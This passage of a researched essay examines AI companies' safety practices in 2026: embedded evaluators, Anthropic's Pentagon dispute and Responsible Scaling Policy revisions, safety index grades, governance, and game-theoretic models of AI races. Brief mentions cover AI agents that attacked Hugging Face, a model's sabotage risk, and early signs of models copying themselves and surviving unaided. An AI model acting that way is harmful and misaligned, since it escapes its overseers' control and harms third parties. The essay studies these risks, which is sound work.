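- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks all four are good choices but that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The other three are more independent, but their access is limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

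If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can't publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. These rules would make it hard to hear from the people most likely to know about a problem, because a worried engineer may not want to ask for OpenAI's approval before talking to an assessor.

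OpenAI had signalled some of this earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for assessors, released ten days after Altman's pledge, included time for it to fix problems before findings are published. That is common practice in computer security, where early publication can help attackers. It is less suitable for a finding that the company ignored its own rules, because the public may need to know about the breach even after it has been fixed.

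OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Its need to reply is some evidence that a norm is forming. A year earlier, nobody would have criticised OpenAI for keeping assessors out of Slack, because no company had promised to let them behave like employees.

The other four signatories have done less. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot that spring, but none of the four, which include xAI and Nvidia, seems to have provided lasting access by early December. So far, the practice has clearly spread to only one competitor, the company with the most embarrassing recent accident.

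### The Pentagon finds other suppliers

A company that works with evaluators gives up some privacy but can still sell all its products. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 tested whether competitors would copy a precaution that lost Anthropic a customer.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and was already helping with military work, but it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Amodei argued that even legal surveillance could be dangerous, because AI could assemble legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anybody's life. He also thought existing models weren't reliable enough to control autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that the law already restricted what it could do, and that a private supplier shouldn't add its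 own limits to military decisions.

Neither side gave in. Anthropic forfeited the contract, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. The contract was worth at most about four days of Anthropic's revenue at the time. The label was much more serious, because it threatened sales to any business that also worked for the Pentagon. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but the legal fight continued.

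Competitors took the business. xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. Altman said it contained the same two prohibitions, but the terms OpenAI published allowed all lawful uses and mostly tied the limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. This protection is weaker because the Pentagon can change its own policy. A few days later, after heavy criticism, OpenAI added clearer language against domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

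Anthropic had some influence here. OpenAI's contract dealt with the same two subjects over which Anthropic had refused, and OpenAI strengthened the part about surveillance under public pressure. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees also signed a letter asking their companies to hold the same limits. The letter supports Amodei's idea that staff carry standards between companies better than his story about recruits does, because the employees, the practice and the date are all public. But the employees' support didn't stop OpenAI from signing, and the Pentagon needed only one good supplier to agree and had at least two.

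Anthropic's limits were also narrower than many people may have assumed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amodei faced questions about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the American campaign against Iran. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. So even if every competitor had copied Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon could still have used AI to help choose targets. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" despite the two limits it had defended.

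Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, but from 2024 to 2026 all four gradually reversed those bans. After joining its competitors in allowing military use, Anthropic resisted the Pentagon on two points.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, publishes an index in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices. Six companies appear in the first edition, the December 2025 edition and the latest one.

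| Company | 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind did a good deal of catching up with Anthropic between 2024 and the end of 2025, but then stopped gaining. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI barely changed, from 0.36 points in December to 0.38 in July, though the letter grades make it look as if OpenAI fell behind. Its lead over Meta shrank from 1.57 to 1.34, while its lead over xAI grew from 1.50 to 2.01. If Anthropic is raising safety standards across the industry, xAI is an exception.

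These comparisons are rough because the panel and the indicators have changed between editions. The index also credits published frameworks and openness about testing, which Anthropic adopted early, so it partly measures how much a company resembles Anthropic. Reviewers rely heavily on public documents and the companies' own answers, so a company can raise its grade by describing its precautions better. Only five of the eight companies had answered the institute's survey when Fortune (2025) covered the December edition.

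A narrower gap could mean that competitors had become more careful or that the leader had become less careful. Both happened to some extent in 2026. Meta published a more detailed framework, while Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, and restoring it was one of the institute's main recommendations to the company. The best overall grade is still only a C+, and even Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of much more powerful AI.

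Meta's grades suggest that regulation gets companies to improve. Its best grade was a C- for its safety framework. Such frameworks began as a voluntary policy at Anthropic, and California and the European Union now include them in their rules for large developers. Meta got an F for existential safety, where companies are still largely free to do as they like.

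## Whether competition has changed the safety-focused companies

A safety-focused company can stay rich and close to the frontier but lose the commitment to safety that made its success worthwhile. OpenAI has changed its legal structure twice since 2015 so it could raise more money from investors. Anthropic has withdrawn its best-known promise, which was to stop building more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind.

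Commercial pressure is the obvious explanation for changes like these, but a company may also have learned something new about the risks or drafted the original commitment badly. If it learned something, it should be able to say what, and should tighten some rules as well as loosen others. If the drafting was bad, the new rules should be clearer but about as strict. Commercial pressure should mostly loosen the rules that cost money, often shortly before they would have applied. Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because people often don't discover that a rule doesn't work until they first have to follow it.

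### OpenAI and its non-profit

Donors pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015 but gave only about $130 million. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the non-profit's control that could raise money from investors. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing power, and it ended up needing even more. The original non-profit structure was partly a planning mistake, since no charity was likely to raise that much.

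The non-profit's directors could still dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 they did, saying that Altman hadn't been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The dismissal had put at risk a deal in which many of them were about to sell shares at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The episode showed that directors with full legal control of a company can still lose if nearly all the staff side with the chief executive. It wasn't simply a victory of profit over safety, because the old board never tied his dismissal to a particular safety decision.

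Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed him there in August to work on alignment. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI disbanded his team too.

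Resignations are a biased sample, since satisfied employees rarely explain in public why they stayed, and two of these researchers joined a competitor. The breakup of the teams is better evidence of a change in priorities, because OpenAI could have replaced their leaders instead of spreading the remaining staff around the company.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit would have kept shares but lost control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the non-profit's control, and it completed a revised restructuring in October 2025. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits. The non-profit held about 26 percent of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft, and kept the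 right to appoint its directors. It also kept a safety committee that can stop a release.

Commercial pressure explains this restructuring much better than new evidence about risk. OpenAI didn't argue that AI had turned out to be safer than it had thought, and SoftBank could have cut its planned funding by billions of dollars if OpenAI had missed the restructuring deadline. The non-profit kept control largely because officials outside the company could block the restructuring. That protection may not last. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure kept it from getting a good price when it went public.

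### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised a pause that applied to better algorithms as well as to more computing power. It wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't excuse dangerous models of its own. It allowed an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

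Anthropic revised the policy several times over the next three years.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | What a careless rival changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards were too weak for its models | Nothing, outside an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Whenever it lacked adequate safeguards against catastrophe | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards |
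| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if all its closest rivals were being careful | Anthropic no longer had to stop |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, but it would "strongly consider" stopping in other cases | As in 3.0 |

The exception in version 2.0 was much wider than the one before it. Williams and Freund, who compared the versions for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that it applied if any developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Yet the opening lines of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection, so a reader who skipped the footnotes would have thought the promise was as firm as before.

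Anthropic also dropped smaller promises. In 2023 it had promised to define its level 4 tests before training any model that needed level 3 safeguards. It dropped that rule in March 2025, calling it needlessly complex, and released its first model with level 3 safeguards less than two months later. Eight days before that release, it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the dangers at that level came mostly from people tricking a model that was already on sale, and that few employees could steal one.

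New evidence or a change of mind about risk explains some of the revisions fairly well. In 2024 Anthropic decided that early signs that a model could copy itself and survive unaided no longer justified level 3 safeguards. It also moved from testing every three months to every six, because frequent tests had left its staff too little time to do them well. The three-month rule was badly drafted. In a public review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities.

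The most important revision is version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second group includes the stronger safeguards, such as security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

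Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model powerful enough to squeeze two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clearly no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until its lead shrinks. If all the competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will wait until it can make one as good. But if Anthropic and two competitors are a few months apart and one of the competitors is careless, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait, because it has no clear lead and its competitors aren't all careful. Anthropic is in roughly this kind of race, by Amodei's account of how close the American companies are.

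### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic described a collective action problem. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it could no longer do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

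This is commercial pressure, though Anthropic's leaders may sincerely see it as a safety argument. They believe the world is safer with Anthropic near the front, so anything that keeps it there looks like a contribution to safety. But this belief can justify giving up almost any precaution that slows the company down. Anthropic also withdrew the promise before it had to choose between the promise and keeping up with rivals. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it stopped and careless competitors went ahead, hadn't yet happened.

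Anthropic (2026) also said, in explaining the new version, that danger thresholds were far harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. This is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a weak reason to drop the pause, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has at least as much reason to stop as one that can.

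Anthropic's strongest evidence, which concerned the safeguards, was the research organisation RAND's view that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible". A company that promised such security before going further might therefore have to stop for years. But competition had changed more than the evidence had since May 2024, when RAND published that judgement. Anthropic kept the promise in three more versions of its policy after that date.

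Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, suggested that people had misunderstood the promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. His account fits the 2024 and 2025 versions, whose footnotes and summaries conflicted. It is less convincing for 2023, when the company told the British government, in Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally". The first version was clear, and it promised more than Anthropic later proved willing to do.

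Anthropic also changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the timing looks bad. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold, but said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that the threshold had been reached. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one and no longer promised to make such a case. But the same day it announced the Opus 4.6 decision, it also published a report that the policy didn't require on the risk of sabotage by that model, so it wasn't trying to avoid the subject altogether.

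Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they thought it dangerous to keep a promise the company wouldn't honour. A company that must stop when its model becomes dangerous has a strong reason to decide that the model isn't dangerous. Without the promise, it can admit that the risk is high and explain why it is going ahead. They also welcomed the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. Anthropic's board and trustees must approve any report in which the company justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk from other companies' models.

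Honesty is an improvement, but it doesn't replace what Anthropic gave up. When a company stops work on a valuable model, nobody can mistake the warning for marketing. A report conceding that the risk is too high would alarm far fewer people if the company kept selling the model. Williams and Freund share this concern, and they also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to lower their own standards without becoming more open.

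### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders tried to protect its purpose through its legal structure as well as its policies. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight each deserves. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, so members of the public can't use this law against Anthropic if they think it has been reckless. The status lets directors turn down profit for the sake of safety but hardly forces them to. Musk's xAI quietly dropped the same kind of status in 2024.

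Control over the directors matters more, and Anthropic has divided it between several groups.

| Group | Votes | Limits on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and can remove a majority of the directors | The founders and employees can overrule it together |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, through a single share | They don't choose most of the directors |
| Employees | A few special matters | They have no say in ordinary decisions |
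| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of general votes | The founders can outvote them |

The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The lawyers who helped design it described a group of experts in AI and ethics that would gain the power to choose most of the board over time (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The present trustees are distinguished, but mostly for work in other fields. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty in October. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees could probably tell if the company were badly run, but they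 would need advice to judge how well its models were trained.

The founders' share is very good protection against investors. Somebody who bought every share on the stock market would still have only 49.9 percent of the votes, and the Trust would still have chosen most of the board. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, which in effect lets those shareholders decide. The share disappears if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public shareholders would then control the general votes, but the Trust would still choose most of the directors.

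Before the share sale, a large enough majority of investors could have taken away the Trust's powers, an arrangement Fortune called a "kill switch". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust if they act together. The employees can vote only on limited matters, presumably including this one. If the Trust's directors dismissed Amodei as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the staff could again decide the outcome, this time by voting as well as by threatening to leave. That might protect Anthropic's mission if the employees cared more about safety than the trustees did, but many of them own shares that would fall in value if the company slowed down.

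Founder control is also common among technology companies, and it protects whatever the founders want. Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to ignore Meta's other shareholders, and Meta has some of the worst safety grades in the industry. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which weakens but doesn't remove their interest in a high share price. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the November sale price, so each would still have about $4 billion after keeping the pledge.

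None of these arrangements protects Anthropic from its competitors. Investors couldn't have forced it to withdraw the promise to pause, and nothing suggests they tried. Anthropic said it was worried about falling behind other developers, and even a founder with 50.1 percent of the votes could share that worry. Anthropic's rules also require the board to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, so the trustees either accepted this change or couldn't prevent it. They gained some power afterward, in April 2026, when Anthropic let them demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer.

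### The pause that Anthropic chose

Until November 2026, Anthropic seemed to have settled on slowing down only if other developers did too. In June it argued that one developer slowing down while the others carried on would do little to reduce the risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm as Claude Team Warns Risks Could Spiral*. Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did too. He also thought Anthropic was playing down, for investors, how much it was willing to give up for safety.

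On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security, and it wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he said the company would postpone the training further if necessary.

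Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required the delay, since the company had no clear lead and its competitors weren't all being careful. But the delay closely resembles what Anthropic promised in 2023, which was to hold back a model if its safeguards weren't ready. So even after withdrawing that promise, Anthropic might still pause alone, but it could choose when to pause, for how long, and whether to tell anybody.

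It is harder to judge how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic already had one of the two top-ranked models on sale, and it had raised $81 billion eleven days earlier. It had also been renting extra computing power at high prices, so a late start could free some capacity for customers or for other stages of training. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. METR's team inside Anthropic might be able to settle the question if the company let it publish the answer.

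### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) bases this on the group's model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces even better AI. The forecasters use it to estimate how much later AI would reach a given level of ability if a company slowed down in a particular way. The results depend on very uncertain assumptions, so the median is the middle of a wide range.

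The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods for six weeks and use those improvements when the run starts. The main loss is whatever help the new model would have given them in the meantime. If it would have made their research 6 percent faster, getting it 42 days late would set them back about two and a half days. This calculation is much simpler than the group's, but it shows how a long delay to one model can become a short delay to the field. Lifland thinks the group's figure is slightly too low.

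The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect because it applies repeatedly. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over more of its research, the group predicts it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The group generously assumes that this rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has promised much less, and if it waits alone, a competitor could reach either milestone first.

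The forecast measures how soon dangerous AI arrives, while Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mostly to improve security and alignment. If better security stopped somebody from stealing the next model, the delay would have been worth far more than three days. Still, the estimate makes the delay less impressive as a sacrifice. If Anthropic loses only a few days of research, it has mostly given up an earlier launch, so it may lose some sales but will probably stay near the frontier.

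Commercial pressure can't easily explain why a company would delay starting its next model, although Anthropic has a business reason to protect that model from theft, and a reputation for caution helps it recruit. New evidence about risk is a better explanation, even without an incident. Amodei wrote in the same essay that AI was overtaking people in one field after another, and losing control of a more capable model is more dangerous. Mowshowitz's view of the company's record is similarly mixed. He concludes that it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

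January will be a better test than November was. Anthropic has said that the next model needs a higher standard of security and alignment, but it hasn't given outsiders a way to tell whether it has met it. If the work isn't finished and OpenAI or Google has just released a better model, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep waiting even though waiting would lose it business.

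## Whether another frontier developer makes the race more dangerous

Even if Anthropic stays careful and persuades its rivals to copy several of its precautions, it is still another strong competitor, which gives them a reason to hurry. Nobody can observe how the 2020s would have gone without Anthropic, so researchers have built simplified models of races to see what happens when a competitor joins.

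### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

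The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to a losing team, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Skimping on safety gains a team little when the maximum capability, µ, is large, because teams then differ a lot in skill. If µ is small, a team can overtake almost any other by taking more risk.

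Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains s × e × d/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by d, so it loses d/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Adding a third team raises that chance to 67 percent.

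Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the average chance of disaster in each case when µ is 1. Δ is the capability gap between the best and second-best teams.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 0.5 |
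|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 50% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own | c/(en − e + 1) | 67% | 75% | 56% | 63% |
| Everybody's | Δ/e | 67% | 75% | 42% | 53% |

A third team makes every case in the table more dangerous, and lower enmity makes every case safer. There are exceptions when teams know only their own capability. For example, if µ is 4 and e is 0.5, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7 to 3.1 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams certainly increase the risk when µ is low, but by their own formula a third team slightly reduces it if enmity is below one-seventh.

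Their most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know their relative positions. Teams that discover they are almost level cut their precautions drastically. That result would be an argument against METR publishing more about what the companies can do, but it depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use a model in which luck also affects who wins. They find that public knowledge of everyone's capability is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive, because some competitors learn that they are far apart and compete less hard.

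### Where a careful entrant does harm

None of these teams is more conscientious than the others, so the model doesn't directly describe a company like Anthropic. But it still shows how a newcomer would affect the race. If two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 know each other's strength and have an enmity of 1, the stronger team leads by 0.4, so the winner's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Adding a third team with a capability of 0.3 changes nothing, but adding one with a capability of 0.8 cuts the lead to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 90 percent.

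This is uncomfortable for Anthropic, because the newcomer does harm by being close to the front, where it is also supposed to have the most influence. It does no harm if it minds losing much less than the others do. With an enmity of 0.25, it wouldn't take the extra risk needed to overtake, and the leader could return to a safety level of 0.4. So a careful company helps most by being willing to come second. If it leads, its good intentions make no difference in this model, because its lead over the next company limits how careful it can be without losing. Anthropic's current policy has a similar logic, in that the company promises to wait mainly when it has a clear lead.

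The political scientist Allan Dafoe describes competitive pressure as how much a competitor's chance of winning rises when it invests a little more in winning and its rivals' investment stays the same. The pressure is zero in a lottery, where effort changes nothing, and close to zero for a company so far ahead or behind that extra effort wouldn't change the result. It is highest when companies are level, which leads them to spend less on everything else they value, including safety. Dafoe is referring only to the part of safety that doesn't help a company win, since companies will fund the rest anyway.

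People seem to behave somewhat like this in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. However, the data didn't support the preregistered comparison between levels of risk, and volunteers in a game have much less to lose than a company does.

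### What the 2026 models add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much an extra competitor might matter. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In it, laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one laboratory ruins them all.

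| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the model to reproduce it, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size. Gan also assumes that extra laboratories add no danger if everyone keeps the same pace, so the whole increase from 53 to 75 percent comes from racing faster.

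The laboratories in the table all spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety. If three of them spent 25 percent instead, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 percent, about the same as with two laboratories spending 5 percent. On these numbers, a third company would have to persuade the entire industry to spend five times as much on safety to offset the risk it added by joining. This is partly because the laboratories race harder when conditions are safer.

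A company already in the race can reduce the risk somewhat by slowing down. If one of Gan's three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule making all three go equally slowly would cut it to 6 percent, so one company slowing down alone achieves about a quarter of the reduction. Gan concludes that the White House Accord wouldn't slow this race because it sets no limit on speed.

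Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more companies make the race faster and riskier. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. If the others are going to cause a catastrophe anyway, a company protects nobody by staying out, so it might as well try to win.

But in their model, rivals should slow down when one company credibly commits to going slowly and investing more in safety, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work. A government-backed laboratory that put safety first could have the same effect. In Gan's model, by contrast, the rivals' response to a little restraint depends on the prize for winning. They slow down if the prize is large compared with what every laboratory keeps whether or not it wins,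 and speed up if it is small.

The commitment has to be credible for this to work. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was the closest a frontier company had come to such a commitment, and Anthropic has since withdrawn it. Anthropic's preference for going slowly gives rivals no reason to relax if they expect it to keep up with them.

Fear of disaster might restrain the companies even without a promise. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that care only about profit and can speed up or pause at any time. The danger grows as the more advanced company gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium but racing forever is not, because at least one company would do better by changing course. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects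 the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Embedded evaluators could therefore reduce the pressure to race as well as catch unsafe practices. A third company might complicate pacing, but Fudenberg and Koh model only two, so their results don't show by how much.

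### Which assumptions fit AI companies

Most of these models include a prize for finishing first. That fits AI poorly so far, since the leading AI system changes every few months and businesses often pay several suppliers. In Lawfare, critics of the race metaphor argue that AI competition has no finish line, and that racing ahead often speeds up competitors because they soon copy what the leader has learned. If there is little to win by being first, an extra company should add less pressure. A prize for finishing first would become much more realistic if self-improving AI let one company pull ahead permanently.

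Copying helps every developer build models faster, but it also makes a lead less valuable, which reduces the pressure to race. Gan shows that if every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. Real companies publish late and keep their best ideas secret, so copying speeds up their work considerably but does little to ease that pressure.

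*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points out that companies may also delay a release to learn from a rival's mistakes. A pioneer that releases first could then make its followers safer to its own disadvantage. The paper's model also produces a race to the bottom when the reward for being first is large, so it doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's safety matters, which is unrealistic for AI today. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous whether or not OpenAI was winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more. If losers' precautions matter, the case against adding another company is stronger when that company is careless and weaker when it is careful, because a careful company adds less danger of its own.

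Many models also make the competitors identical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes that its two players learn about safety at the same rate, and lists this among its limitations. Anthropic's case depends on the companies being different. It also depends on their copying one another's precautions, which neither Gan nor Armstrong and colleagues model. Their models include the main risk of a new competitor but leave out the main benefit its founders claim for it. They are good evidence that the risk is real but can't show that it outweighs the benefit.

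### When companies can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat the race as a problem that companies can sometimes solve together. All three were at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of safety and expects the others to do the same, while they go on competing over everything else. They list five things that make this more likely:

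- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates loses little if the others don't.
- A company that cheats gains little.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The frontier companies do well on the second and fifth factors, because a catastrophe would ruin all of them. They do badly on trust, because a company that slows down alone can lose customers within weeks, and one that cheats could gain a great deal if better AI helps it build better AI. Adding another company makes trust harder because it might cheat too. Anthropic could make up for this by showing that outside checks are practical, since companies need less trust when someone can verify what their rivals are doing.

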